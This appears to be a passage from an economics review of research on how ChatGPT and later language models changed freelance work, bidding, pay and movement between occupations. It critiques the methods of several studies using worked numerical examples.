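Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that language models had opposite effects in two freelance markets, each roughly the size of a subcategory on the platform they studied. They matched translators and web developers with similar freelancers in construction design, which language models had barely touched, and compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023. Translators accepted 9.0% fewer translation jobs a month and earned 29.7% less from them, while web developers accepted 6.4% more web jobs and earned 66.5% more.

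The direction of the earnings estimates is more believable than their size. Freelancers in these data accepted no job in their main market in about four months out of five. Qiao and colleagues used the logarithm of earnings, which doesn't exist for zero, so they must have added a small amount, usually $1, to every month's earnings. On that scale, going from $0 to $100 is a very large increase. If 11 in every 100 developers earned $100 in a month instead of nothing, the estimate would be about 66%, although average earnings would have risen by only $11.

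The gain for web developers may not be real. Photography had the largest increase in jobs of the 13 markets that Qiao and colleagues examined, at about 24%, and ChatGPT can hardly have helped photographers more than anyone else. More likely, construction designers, the comparison group, had a bad year, which would make every other market look better. Measured against photographers instead, web developers lost roughly 14% of their jobs and translators about 26%. The loss for web developers would fit the fall in coding posts that Demirci and colleagues found.

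Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast between translators and web developers with a model of competing workers. Let *a* be the share of a job's tasks that AI can complete. AI cuts the worker's cost per job from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*, but it also lowers the market's potential, *S*(*a*), because some clients stop hiring. With *n* identical workers, each does

q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] / [b(n + 1)]

jobs, where *b* measures how fast the price falls as workers supply more. Suppose *c* is 60 and *S*(*a*) is 100 − 60*a*². The top line is 40 when AI can do nothing, rises to 55 when it can do half the tasks, and falls back to 40 when it can do them all. Workers benefit from better AI up to the halfway point and lose from any improvement after it. Qiao and colleagues call this the inflection point. They think ChatGPT had already passed it for translation in late 2022, but not for web development.

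To test this, they estimated separate effects for the original ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, and for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Writers lost jobs after both releases. Financial planners and information security specialists gained jobs after the first release and lost some of that gain after the second. As the model predicts, no market went from losses to gains. This is weak support for the model, because the releases were less than four months apart and the effect of GPT-4 on the number of jobs was statistically indistinguishable from zero in seven of the 13 markets.

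The model also keeps the number of workers fixed, so it can't predict who leaves. Qiao and colleagues report that experienced translators "seem more likely to exit", but they observed fewer accepted jobs, not exits. Translators with an above-median number of past jobs lost about 13.6% of their translation jobs, compared with 4.3% for the rest. Experienced translators may have expected demand to fall and chosen to leave. Or clients may have stopped paying for experience, and these translators kept bidding but won fewer jobs. Less experienced translators also had fewer jobs to lose.

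The study also cannot show whether translators took up other work. Translation's share of all the jobs they accepted fell by 5.7 percentage points, but Qiao and colleagues recorded the share as zero in any month without a translation job. The share therefore falls both when a translator switches to other work and when a translator finds no work at all.

### Leaving a domain and bidding less

Bids give a better view of workers' own decisions. In *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, published in *Organization Science*, Yiu, Seamans, Raj and Liu study freelancers who were already active on Upwork when ChatGPT appeared. They use difference-in-differences to compare freelancers by how exposed their work was beforehand. Exposed freelancers shifted away from their previous domains and towards higher-value contracts. Highly skilled freelancers were less likely than others to cut back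 their bidding, change domain or shift to higher-value contracts.

A "domain" here can be a narrow category. In their 2024 presentation of the project, Yiu and colleagues counted changes in a freelancer's main specialisation. Their results are good evidence that exposed freelancers drop specialisations, but they don't show how many stopped doing writing work altogether.

According to an earlier draft from the project, as reported by Knowledge at Wharton, freelancers placed 51% to 62% fewer bids after ChatGPT's release. This much-quoted figure covers all freelancers who had been active for at least three months before the release, whatever their exposure, so it doesn't measure the effect of exposure.

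The 2024 presentation compared freelancers' behaviour with a control period from June 2021 to May 2022. Many people who bid in one season have stopped a year later, and this comparison removes such turnover only if it was the same in both years. Anything else that changed on Upwork between those years, such as the economy or the number of competitors, is also counted as an effect of ChatGPT. Total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady while many new freelancers joined, so many of the missing bids may have had little to do with a shortage of work. Liu and colleagues' figure of 16.8% is closer to an effect of exposure because it comes from comparing exposed markets with less exposed ones, although it includes newcomers' bids.

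Two other results in the presentation were that freelancers concentrated on fewer specialisations and that their bids became less like their earlier ones. The fall in bidding could also explain part of both results, through the false drops described earlier.

The draft and the published paper seem to conflict on contract values. In the draft, according to Knowledge at Wharton, freelancers in fields that attracted more competitors, such as software development, bid for a smaller share of jobs worth over $1,000, and the shift was especially noticeable among the highly skilled. In the published paper, exposed freelancers moved towards higher-value contracts. Both can be true if competition pushed most people towards lower-value jobs but pushed exposed workers less far. The published result is better evidence of the effect of exposure because it comes from comparing people with different exposure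 over the same months.

The move upmarket makes sense if clients use AI mainly for small jobs. According to the CSH summary, short-term contracts suffered most in 2023. A writer who used to sell $50 product descriptions may have only the $1,000 white papers left to sell.

### Why skilled freelancers stay

Yiu and colleagues attribute the stability of highly skilled freelancers to higher adjustment costs, which could include losing a reputation built in one field. But skilled writers might also stay because their old work still pays better. Suppose Farah's reputation gives her a 14% chance of winning each $240 writing contract she bids on after the shock. Each bid then returns 0.14 × (240 − 40), or $28, so she would turn down web work at $16 even if learning it were free.

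Separating the two explanations requires knowing what skilled freelancers could earn elsewhere, which bids alone don't show. Hui and colleagues' results slightly favour adjustment costs, since top writers apparently lost at least as much as others, yet skilled freelancers moved less. But skilled freelancers could still have been earning more than a newcomer would in another field. Instead of moving, they could also advertise AI skills within their existing domains, and in the 2024 presentation experienced and skilled freelancers were more likely than others to start doing so.

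### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Hui, Qiao and Yiu and their colleagues studied the first year of ChatGPT, when the best public models were GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. Later data suggest that the losses in exposed work have grown.

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed the contracts of 49,610 Upwork freelancers up to March 2026. Each freelancer had at least one contract in 2022. They assigned exposure to each of 102 subcategories of work. Contracts in translation, the most exposed work, fell by about 7.0% relative to unexposed work over the whole period after the release. In the last four quarters, the gap was 9.6%.

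Siddiq and Zhang took each person's subcategory from their profile in March 2026, assuming that few people had changed it. They acknowledge that if many writers had moved to less exposed subcategories, the figures would understate the loss in writing. Their sample also leaves out anyone who had closed their account.

Clients now seem to choose differently too. Siddiq and Zhang predicted each freelancer's contracts from their self-description, credentials, reputation and price. In exposed work, price came to contribute more to the prediction and the other three less. Part of the decline in those three follows automatically from the fall in contracts, but the growing role of price doesn't. Freelancers with strong profiles lost some of their advantage, and cheaper ones gained work.

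This could weaken skilled freelancers' main reason to stay. If a reputation in writing brings in fewer contracts than it did in 2023, a writer loses less by switching to other work. Skilled freelancers might therefore move more now than Yiu and colleagues found, although a writer who switched to web development would still lack reviews there.

AI can also make applications less informative. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, simulate a market in which anyone can produce a well-tailored application, so clients learn little from reading it. In the simulation, clients hire the most able workers 19% less often and the least able 14% more often. Switching to another kind of work, such as web development, wouldn't help an able freelancer avoid this, because clients read applications there too.

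Web developers still seemed to be doing well in mid-2025. According to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), Upwork found that freelancers with coding in at least a quarter of their work earned 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022. Some of that may be inflation. Upwork also reported less demand for repetitive coding, so the market may have been weaker for a beginner who moved from writing to web development.

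### Clients who stop buying freelance work

Some clients have stopped using freelance platforms. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, the expense management company where Stevens works, to measure what firms paid to freelance sites and to two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. All the firms had bought freelance work in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The share of the firms' total spending that went to freelance sites fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to the AI companies rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used freelance sites in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

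Some of these firms would have stopped hiring freelancers anyway. A firm that needed a logo in 2022 may not have needed one in 2025, so in any group chosen because it was buying freelance work, the number of buyers will tend to fall. To allow for this, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had relied on them only a little. The heavy users cut freelance spending more and increased AI spending more, adding about 3 cents of AI spending for every dollar they cut from freelance work. In the next group, the figure was 30 cents.

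Neither figure measures the cost of replacing a freelancer with AI, because a firm that stopped paying Upwork may have hired an employee, paid the same freelancer directly or cancelled the project. Stevens also points out that the figures leave out the engineers and infrastructure needed to run AI, and that the heavy users' spending on freelancers had already fallen between late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

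The records don't separate kinds of work, so they can't show whether clients stopped hiring writers sooner than web developers. If clients are leaving for reasons that affect every kind of freelance work, Farah gains less by moving from writing to web development, and leaving the market becomes more attractive.

### The reasons freelancers give

Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 reported both. Hasan recruited them through personal networks and Facebook groups. All had active profiles, and 25 were students. The interviews can therefore explain why some people stay or change, but they can't show how common each reason is, and the sample excludes people who had left the market.

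Of the 16 who saw AI replacing work, 11 expected it to mostly affect beginners, basic tasks or other fields rather than their own work. Enamul Haque, a web developer, said AI had been very bad for graphic designers and writers but that web work was still in high demand. Someone who believes this has no reason to drop web development. Ten of the 30 said AI forced them to change or update their skills, but this can also mean learning to use AI in the work they already do.

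Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which workers use AI to stay competitive, but the price of their work falls when competitors and clients use it too. Farah's figures show how this could happen. If she alone had the model, she would still have a 10% chance of earning $200, but for two hours' work instead of five, and her return would rise from $10 to $16 a bid. Once everyone has it, her return is $8.40 if she uses it and $4.20 if she doesn't. Using AI is therefore her best choice, even though she was better off before anyone had it. Hasan presents the bind as a hypothesis, and no participant said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices.

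A client can push down a price without using AI. Israt Jahan, who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing, said clients offered less, arguing that "I can do this with AI, too." Exposure scores would miss a price drop caused only by a client's belief that AI could do the work.

Sajjad Hossain moved from graphic design to academic writing. Freelancers he knew used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people were now doing it for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. He said he moved mainly because much of the basic design work had also gone. His new work is exposed too, because language models can do academic writing cheaply, just as image generators can do graphic design. Such a move can still make sense if the new work pays better for the time being, so dropping one kind of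 exposed work doesn't necessarily reduce a worker's exposure.

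## What workers add after the shock

Like Sajjad Hossain, other workers moved from one exposed field to another. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers on one large platform shifted their bids towards programming, although demand for programming was also falling. Liu and colleagues found this in the platform's jobs and bids from September 2021 to August 2023. They don't name the platform, but it is listed on a stock market and has more than 70 million registered users, which fits Freelancer.com.

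### Sorting the jobs into markets

Clients on the platform label each job with skill tags, such as copy editing or Python. The 1.6 million jobs had 2,719 different tags in 485,370 combinations, or 409,119 without the image-related ones. Liu and colleagues used a language model to convert each combination into a list of numbers, so that similar combinations had similar lists. A clustering program then grouped similar combinations into the 1,083 markets. A job tagged "blog writing" would probably share a market with one tagged "article writing", so the markets are about as narrow as specialisations.

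To measure exposure, the researchers matched each tag to the most similar of 774 occupations that already had a score for exposure to language models. A market's score is the average of its tags' scores, with common tags counting for more. Markets counted as exposed if they scored above 0.4, the median for occupations that matched any tag. About 85% of markets counted as exposed, since clients on the platform mostly buy text or code. These included all of the markets where more than half of the tags concerned programming, which made up 39% of the total.

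Liu and colleagues got similar main results when they instead used scores based on whether a model could halve the time a task takes. The estimated fall in jobs was slightly larger and the fall in bids somewhat smaller.

### From log points to percentages

The estimates come from difference-in-differences on the natural logarithm of each monthly total, so they are in log points. If β is the estimate, then

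percentage change = 100 × (eᵝ − 1)

For jobs, β is −0.221, and e to the power −0.221 is 0.80, so exposed markets lost about 20% of their jobs relative to less exposed ones, not the 22.1% given earlier. That figure and the earlier 16.8% follow the paper in treating log points as percentages. The resulting error is tiny for small changes but grows quickly with their size. A coefficient of −0.05 means a fall of 4.9%, while −0.7 means a fall of about 50%.

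These are the converted results, all relative to less exposed markets:

| Monthly outcome | Estimate, all exposed markets | All exposed markets | Exposed, not programming | Programming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jobs posted | −0.221 | −20% | −21% | −18% |
| Bids | −0.168 | −15% | −21% | −8% |
| Bids per job | +0.138 | +15% | +9% | +22% |
| Value of completed contracts | −0.315 | −27% | −29% | −24% |
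| Number of completed contracts | −0.102 | −10% | −10% | −10% |

The paper's text also gives −0.346 as the estimate for the value of completed contracts in all exposed markets, but its tables give that estimate for exposed markets other than programming.

Competition for exposed jobs probably rose, but by an uncertain amount. If jobs fell by 20% and bids by 15%, bids per job should have risen by only about 5%, not the estimated 15%. Some markets had no jobs in some months, so Liu and colleagues added 1 to every figure before taking logarithms, which made the estimates inconsistent. Adding 1 has little effect in a large market but hides much of the change in a small one. When a market goes from two jobs to one, the logarithm of jobs falls by 0.69, but the logarithm of jobs plus 1 falls by only 0.41.

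Clients reacted before freelancers did. In a separate analysis of only the exposed markets, job posts fell about 10% below their earlier trend as soon as ChatGPT appeared, while bids did not fall immediately. Both then declined month by month, with job posts falling faster than bids.

### More competition for fewer programming jobs

Most of the extra competition for jobs was in programming, where jobs fell almost as much as in other exposed markets but bids fell far less. In those other markets, bids fell by about as much as jobs.

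Programming jobs had always paid better, averaging $345 compared with $239 for other jobs. Liu and colleagues found no sign that this gap in clients' budgets had widened. Programming also did not attract more newly registered freelancers than other exposed markets did, so the researchers conclude that existing freelancers must have moved into it.

The market figures alone don't support that conclusion. Programmers may simply have been slower than writers to stop bidding, perhaps because the model saved them more hours per job, which could explain the figures even if nobody added a new kind of work. On Upwork, Yiu and colleagues similarly found that established freelancers were less likely to cut their bidding or change domain where the supply of labour rose, as it did in software development. According to Knowledge at Wharton, many of the additional bidders were from other countries, and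 the researchers suggest that AI helped them overcome language barriers or a lack of formal training.

Liu and colleagues looked for further evidence of movement by separating scripting languages, which are easier to learn, from compiled ones. Bids for scripting work fell by about 6%, not statistically distinguishable from zero, while bids for compiled work fell by 12%. They suggest that freelancers could enter the easier languages more freely. But jobs also fell less in scripting, by 17% compared with 21%, so bids per job rose by similar amounts, about 13% in scripting and 11% in compiled languages.

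Demand for programming may not have fallen everywhere. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu also found fewer coding posts, but Qiao and colleagues found that web developers won more work relative to construction designers. On the platform where freelancers shifted towards programming, however, they were competing for fewer programming jobs.

### Programming's share of each freelancer's bids

The 132,260 freelancers who bid both before and after the release provide better evidence of movement. Liu and colleagues calculated the share of each job's tags that concerned programming, then took each freelancer's monthly average across the jobs they bid for. A job tagged "copywriting", "SEO" and "HTML" would count as one third programming. The average across the sample was 32%, so many of these freelancers were already bidding for programming work.

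After ChatGPT's release, programming's average share rose by 5 percentage points compared with its earlier trend. It rose by 2.3 points more among freelancers whose earlier bids had all been in exposed markets than among those whose bids had all been in less exposed ones. Most of the 5-point rise therefore seems to have little to do with how exposed a freelancer's old work was. ChatGPT may have made programming easier for everybody, but clients may also have started putting programming tags on jobs that used to go without them.

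A kind of work can also make up a larger share of bids without anyone bidding for more of it. If a freelancer bids for eight writing jobs and two programming jobs a month, and later for only two of each, programming rises from 20% to 50% of their bids. A writer who bids for a programming job for the first time has added a kind of work, but may raise the average by only a point or two. The published averages combine both kinds of change. Counting the freelancers who first bid for a programming job after the release would separate them.

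*The Invisible Hand* finds a change that looks more like adding kinds of work in Freelancer.com data from January 2022 to April 2024. After freelancers first bid for a job involving ChatGPT, the median number of skill tags across the jobs they bid for rose from 59 to 66. The study had no comparison group, though, and people who keep bidding will encounter new tags anyway. Few freelancers can be good at 59 things, so the tags are a better measure of what people apply for than of what they can do.

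### Who shifted towards programming

Established freelancers shifted most. Liu and colleagues report these effects of exposure on programming's share of bids:

| Group | Share before | Effect of exposure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five-star rating | 36% | +7.0 points |
| Lower rating or none | 28% | +1.4 points |
| Earned money before the release | 39% | +10.8 points |
| Earned nothing before the release | not given | −0.7 points |

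Freelancers who had been on the platform longer also shifted more, while those in rich and poor countries shifted about equally. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognise new knowledge, take it in and use it. On this view, ChatGPT makes it easier to move into programming, but mostly for people who were already good at learning.

However, their "low-skilled" groups consist mainly of people without a track record. About three quarters of the sample had no reviews, and an excellent programmer who had never won a contract would be grouped with someone with no useful skills.

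Part of the gap also comes from the comparison group, freelancers with no exposure. In a regression on the whole sample, five-star freelancers in this group moved away from programming by about 8 points relative to unrated ones. Among fully exposed freelancers, those with five stars moved towards programming by only about 4.5 points relative to unrated ones.

Part of the remaining gap could come from chance. Suppose a freelancer is equally likely to bid on programming or video editing each time, and placed only two bids before the release. She has a one in four chance of having bid only on video editing, in which case she counts as unexposed and later seems to move towards programming. She is just as likely to have bid only on programming, in which case she counts as exposed and later seems to move away from it. Chance therefore makes exposed freelancers look less inclined to take up programming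 than they are.

This error shrinks as people place more bids. Freelancers with earlier earnings placed roughly four or five bids in a typical month, compared with about one for the full sample. The error would therefore lower the estimates more for inexperienced freelancers, making established ones look more mobile by comparison. It can't be very large if most freelancers keep to a narrow set of skills, as Liu and colleagues say they do, but it could easily account for the small negative figure among freelancers with no earlier earnings.

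### What the movers earned

Liu and colleagues count freelancers as movers if programming made up a larger share of their bids after the release than before. They compare exposed movers with less exposed movers, and do the same for non-movers. Among people with earlier earnings, exposed movers' earnings per bid rose by about 13% relative to those of less exposed movers, but their total earnings did not change significantly. Exposed non-movers' total earnings fell by about 19% relative to those of less exposed non-movers.

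Moving into programming may not have protected people's incomes. Movers are defined by what they did after the shock, and some may have kept bidding for programming jobs because they had already won one. Suppose 100 writers each bid for a few programming jobs. Twenty win a contract, keep bidding, and earn $300 a month more than before. The other 80 win nothing, go back to writing, and earn $100 a month less as demand falls. Only the 20 would count as movers, so moving would appear to raise incomes, even though the 100 writers who tried it lost an average of $20 a month.

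The definition is also very loose, because an increase from 30% to 31% is enough to count. Movers account for just over half of the monthly records in the whole sample, close to what random variation in people's bids might produce. Among people with earlier earnings, they account for about two thirds.

When Liu and colleagues include freelancers who had earned nothing before the release, they find no statistically significant effect on earnings for movers or non-movers. Established freelancers may still have benefited, since people without earlier earnings had no earnings to lose and would dilute any effect. But people with earlier earnings account for only about 18% of the monthly records, so any benefit went to a minority.

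The 19% estimate also needs careful interpretation, because most freelancers earn nothing in most months and Liu and colleagues again added 1 before taking logarithms. If a paid month typically brings in $300, the estimate could mean that exposed non-movers were paid in about four fewer months out of every hundred. For someone previously paid in 13 months out of a hundred, that would be a loss of more than a quarter of their paid months.

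### The freelancers who left

These comparisons include only workers who stayed on the platform long enough to bid after the release. Suppose 40 of 100 exposed writers leave and 30 of the remaining 60 add programming. Half of the writers in the sample would then have added programming, compared with 30% of all the writers who were exposed.

Liu and colleagues' sample accounts for 60% of all bids, so these freelancers matter to the platform, but they may not resemble the people who left. The share therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim that the sample is still representative. The sample's 6.7% share of all bidders, however, overstates the problem, because the two million bidders include people who joined after the release and so had no earlier work to drop.

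A sample that includes only workers who stayed on a platform could overstate adaptation and understate harm. Liu and colleagues cite Lysyakov and Viswanathan (2023), who studied an earlier technology, an AI system for designing logos, after a crowdsourcing site introduced it. Less able designers left the site, while more able ones moved to more demanding logo contests or to other kinds of design.

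### Winning contracts in programming

Completed contracts, a stricter test than bids, fell by about 10% both in programming and in other exposed markets, although bids held up much better in programming. Liu and colleagues estimate that contracts per bid fell by about 14% more in programming than in other exposed markets.

The added competition therefore didn't increase the amount of work. Writers may have won programming contracts that would otherwise have gone to established programmers, or hardly any writers may have won one. The market totals are consistent with both, but records of each freelancer's first programming contract would show which happened.

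Even winning a contract doesn't prove that a freelancer has the skill to do the job. *Making Talk Cheap* covers coding jobs on Freelancer.com, the kind of work these freelancers were bidding for. Before language models spread, a markedly better-tailored application raised a freelancer's chance of being hired by the same amount as a $26 cut in price, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Clients had good reason to value tailoring, because freelancers who tailored their applications were more likely to complete the job. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted completion, so clients will probably hire some beginners who can't finish the work.

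Freelancers who really have learned to program have trouble proving it to clients. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026) uses the term "invisible competencies" for skills that freelancers acquire with AI but can't credibly demonstrate. The number of freelancers who win contracts for the new work may therefore be lower than the number who can do it, while the number who bid is probably higher. The freelancers in the study used AI to plan their learning and explore new skills, but not as their main source of instruction, because its answers were inconsistent, often didn't fit their situation, and took time to check.

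### Do skilled freelancers move more or less?

On Upwork, skilled freelancers changed their work less than others did, which seems to contradict the results on programming. But the two research teams measured different things:

| | Liu and colleagues | Yiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Probably Freelancer.com | Upwork |
| Skilled freelancers | Those with a five-star rating, or with any earnings before the release | Those whose completed jobs required a higher skill level, according to the clients |
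| Move | More programming in the mix of bids | Any change in the mix of specialisations |
| Comparison | Across all fields | Within the same speciality and month |
| Result | Skilled freelancers moved more | Skilled freelancers moved less |

The definitions of skill differ so much that both results could be true of the same people. For example, freelancers who have never won a contract might change their mix of work by 0 points, those who have won easy contracts by 12, and those who have won difficult ones by 6. Freelancers with contracts would then change more than those without, as Liu and colleagues found, and those with difficult contracts would change less than those with easy ones, as Yiu and colleagues found. The Upwork measure of skill requires completed jobs, so it can't describe freelancers who have never won a contract.

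Whether a freelancer counts as a mover depends just as much on the work they move into. Gita, a five-star web developer who also writes, goes from 60% programming and 40% writing to 80% and 20%. She counts as a mover in the programming study, but her main specialisation on Upwork would stay the same. Henrik, a beginner, switches from blog articles to advertising copy. He would have a new main specialisation on Upwork, while his share of programming stays at zero. Skilled freelancers in the programming study started with more programming in their bids, so some of their movement may have been like Gita's.

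The two teams' explanations are also compatible. Able people may learn programming more easily, as Liu and colleagues argue, and also have more to lose by leaving a field where clients know them, which is the adjustment cost in *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*. Such people would add programming without dropping anything. That would appear as a move when measured by programming's share, but might not when measured by main specialisation. This seems the most likely reading, though neither team has tested it.

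The two teams could settle much of their disagreement with existing records. Each could apply the other's definition of skill. Yiu and colleagues could count moves into programming separately. Liu and colleagues could measure changes across all 1,083 markets, compare people who started in the same market, and use equal numbers of bids for experienced and inexperienced freelancers.

If the results still conflicted, differences between the platforms might explain why. About 92% of the freelancers on the platform that Liu and colleagues studied come from developing economies, where a programming contract may be worth more relative to local wages. But Liu and colleagues found no difference between freelancers from rich and poor countries, which counts against this explanation.

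Liu and colleagues can't tell whether ChatGPT itself enabled anyone to program, because they don't know who used it. They propose an experiment that would give a random group of freelancers access to particular AI tools and track their bids. Tracking contracts as well would show whether clients hired the freelancers for the new work.

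## How technology changes which occupations a worker can enter

Freelancers shifted towards programming while clients were posting fewer programming jobs, so rising demand can't explain the move. A technology can also change what economists call occupational accessibility, which is how easily workers from one occupation can enter another with the skills they have.

Demand for workers in an occupation and how easy it is to enter can change separately. Suppose Ines is a payroll clerk who might become an accountant. If firms start hiring more accountants but want the same skills as before, she has more reason to move, but the move is no easier. If clerks and accountants both start doing most of their work in the same software, the move becomes easier, even if the number of accounting jobs stays the same.

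### The spread of digital skills from 2011 to 2019

Dupuy and colleagues tried to separate the two effects for the digital tools of the 2010s, such as databases and office software. They collected the skills that employers asked for in nearly all online job advertisements in the United States between 2011 and 2019, about 13,000 skills. They then averaged the skills of eight occupations of IT engineers and technicians at the start of the period to get a digital profile. They kept this profile fixed because IT work was changing too, and updating the profile would have mixed those changes with changes in other occupations.

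The digital distance between two occupations is the difference between their angular distances from the profile. For example, if payroll clerks were 70 degrees from the profile in 2011 and accountants were 55, the digital distance between them was 15 degrees. If payroll clerks were at 60 degrees and accountants at 50 by 2019, that distance had fallen to 10.

The digital distance between two occupations, which compares only how closely each resembles IT work, fell for 65% of pairs and rose for 35%. A nurse and a carpenter who are both 80 degrees from the IT profile have a digital distance of zero, however different their work is, so a fall in digital distance doesn't mean that a pair's skills became more similar overall. About 60% of occupations moved closer to IT work. The skills that contributed most were SQL, a language for querying databases, and Microsoft Office.

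To see whether people moved accordingly, Dupuy and colleagues used French payroll records to count moves among 385 narrow occupations between 2018 and 2019. The records cover nearly all of the country's employees but not its freelancers. Combining American advertisements with French moves helps because French workers' moves can't have changed what American employers asked for. It also adds error wherever the same occupation changed differently in the two countries.

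They fitted what economists call a gravity equation, after the models that explain trade between countries by their size and distance:

moves from *i* to *j* = exp(origin *i* + destination *j* + β × change in digital distance + other differences between *i* and *j*)

The origin term accounts for the factors that make people leave an occupation, and the destination term accounts for those that attract people to one, including demand for its workers. The remaining variation shows whether clerks moved into accounting more than its general attractiveness would predict.

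In the preferred version, which controls for other skills, an increase in digital distance of one standard deviation (a typical difference between pairs of occupations) was associated with about 12% fewer moves. Without those controls the figure was 31%, so most of the raw relationship came from other similarities between occupations.

The 12% estimate is plausible but not very secure. When Dupuy and colleagues excluded every pair of occupations that included an IT occupation, the estimate barely changed. It was no longer statistically significant in their preferred version, though it was significant in several others. They also compared the same pairs at the start and end of the decade. Again, pairs that became digitally closer exchanged more workers. But pairs that grew further apart in their other skills also exchanged more workers, when greater skill distance should have reduced these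 moves.

### How much extra movement this caused

The estimates for pairs of occupations can't simply be added up. If there are 100 vacancies for accountants and it becomes easier for clerks to fill them, the extra clerks take jobs that other people would have taken. Dupuy and colleagues therefore put their estimates into a matching model, in which each pairing of a worker with a job has a higher value when the worker's old occupation is closer to the new one. The number of moves between two occupations rises with this value and falls with what the workers and employers could get elsewhere. Pay adjusts until every job is filled and every worker either has a job or is not employed.

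They then simulated the decade with digital distances frozen at their 2011 level, and again with each occupation's share of employment frozen instead. The changes in accessibility raised movement between occupations by 3.3%, compared with 15% for the changes in demand:

| Workers | Extra moves from accessibility | As a share of the demand effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 3.3% | 21% |
| High-skilled occupations | just over 5% | about 50% |
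| Low-skilled occupations | about 2% | about 10% |

The last column overstates how much more accessibility affected high-skilled workers than low-skilled ones. Dividing the second column by the third gives a demand effect of roughly 10% for high-skilled occupations and 20% for low-skilled ones. The share is higher for high-skilled workers partly because changes in demand moved fewer of them.

The average number of people moving between two different occupations fell from 26.0 in 2011–12 to 23.3 in 2018–19. The 3.3% increase is relative to a simulated France in which digital distances hadn't changed, so something else must have reduced mobility by more.

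The comparison with demand may understate the importance of accessibility, because the 15% includes changes in demand from every cause, such as trade or an ageing population. Technology's own effect on demand was probably smaller.

The extra moves were mostly from shrinking occupations to growing ones. Accessibility raised these moves by 4.1% and moves in the opposite direction by 2.3%. Slightly less than half of the extra movement happened because workers were more productive in their new jobs. Dupuy and colleagues suggest that better information about other careers may explain some of the rest.

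### Would generative AI have the same effect?

Generative AI would probably have to give occupations skills in common to open them to workers in the same way. Dupuy and colleagues distinguished pairs of occupations that had become more similar by adopting the same digital skills from pairs that had become more similar by dropping the same older skills. Workers moved more between occupations that had adopted the same digital skills, but dropping the same older skills had no detectable effect on moves.

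If writers, lawyers and analysts all come to spend their time instructing language models and checking the output, that would resemble adoption. If the models simply make drafting skills unnecessary, that would resemble abandonment, and the French results give little reason to expect more movement between occupations. But the evidence for this distinction is weak, because the adoption estimate is significant only at the 10% level and its difference from the abandonment estimate could be due to chance.

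Employers would also have to recognise the skills that two occupations share, and freelancers already have trouble proving what they learned with AI. Licensing requirements would still block some moves, even between occupations that need very similar skills.

Finally, the newly accessible work must be less exposed to automation than the old work. Fan (2026) gives the example of a data analyst whose easiest moves are into financial analysis and market research, which are just as exposed to AI. A move into management would help more but is harder. Many exposed workers could therefore have plenty of accessible occupations, none of them safer than their current one.

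### The race between productivity and scarcity

Easier entry also affects pay. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, model an occupation's expertise requirement, meaning the specialised knowledge, training or credentials a worker needs to do the work professionally. In their basic model, each worker has a single level of expertise and can enter any occupation whose requirement is no higher than that level.

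Generative AI can change the expertise an occupation requires in two ways. It can take over some tasks completely, so workers no longer need the expertise for them, or it can make the remaining tasks easier by guiding workers through them. For example, a nurse practitioner with an AI assistant might carry out parts of a diagnosis that used to need a physician.

AI makes each worker more productive, which usually raises pay, but it also lets more people qualify for an occupation, which reduces the premium for being scarce. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's key equation, the change in an occupation's wage is a term for the productivity gain minus a term for the number of newly qualified workers. The weight of each term depends on how strongly demand responds to price.

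A standard supply-and-demand formula shows the same race:

new wage = old wage × *A*^(1 − 1/σ) × *L*^(−1/σ)

*A* is output per hour and *L* is the number of workers, both relative to their old levels. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a city has 1,000 bookkeepers earning $30 an hour, and σ is 1.5:

| Change | Output per hour | Bookkeepers | Hourly wage |
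|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.0 | 1,000 | $30.00 |
| AI makes bookkeepers more productive | 1.1 | 1,000 | $30.97 |
| AI lets 100 more people in | 1.0 | 1,100 | $28.15 |
| Both | 1.1 | 1,100 | $29.06 |

If the number of bookkeepers rose by 10%, productivity would have to rise by 21% to keep the wage at $30. If σ were below 1, higher productivity would itself lower the wage, because customers would buy only a little more bookkeeping as it became cheaper.

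To measure the two forces, Hosseini and Lichtinger used language models to rate how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks in 923 American occupations needs, and how much it would need if the worker had a capable AI assistant. Occupations with nearly the same exposure differed greatly in how many new people could enter them, so exposure scores alone are a poor guide to future competition.

AI saves steadily more time in occupations that require more expertise. The number of workers who newly qualify also rises with the expertise required, but drops sharply for the occupations that require the most. If surgery required slightly less expertise, hardly anyone would newly qualify, because few people are close to meeting the current requirement.

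In the simulations, pay rises most in the highest-paid occupations, where productivity increases and few new workers enter. Upper-middle occupations also become much more productive, but their workers become much less scarce. Low-paid occupations gain little productivity, but some of their workers leave for better jobs, which raises pay for those who remain. Overall, wage inequality between occupations increases because easier entry offsets only part of the widening caused by productivity gains.

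Hosseini and Lichtinger built a second model in which the difficulty of a move depends on both occupations, so that it is easier for a nurse to become a doctor than to become a lawyer. They fitted it to American workers' observed moves between occupations. In the model, easier retraining by itself reduces inequality between occupations by about 9% in the long run, and about 80% of that reduction comes within nine years. The 9% leaves out the productivity gains, so it isn't a forecast that AI will make pay more equal.

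### Augmentation, automation and simplification

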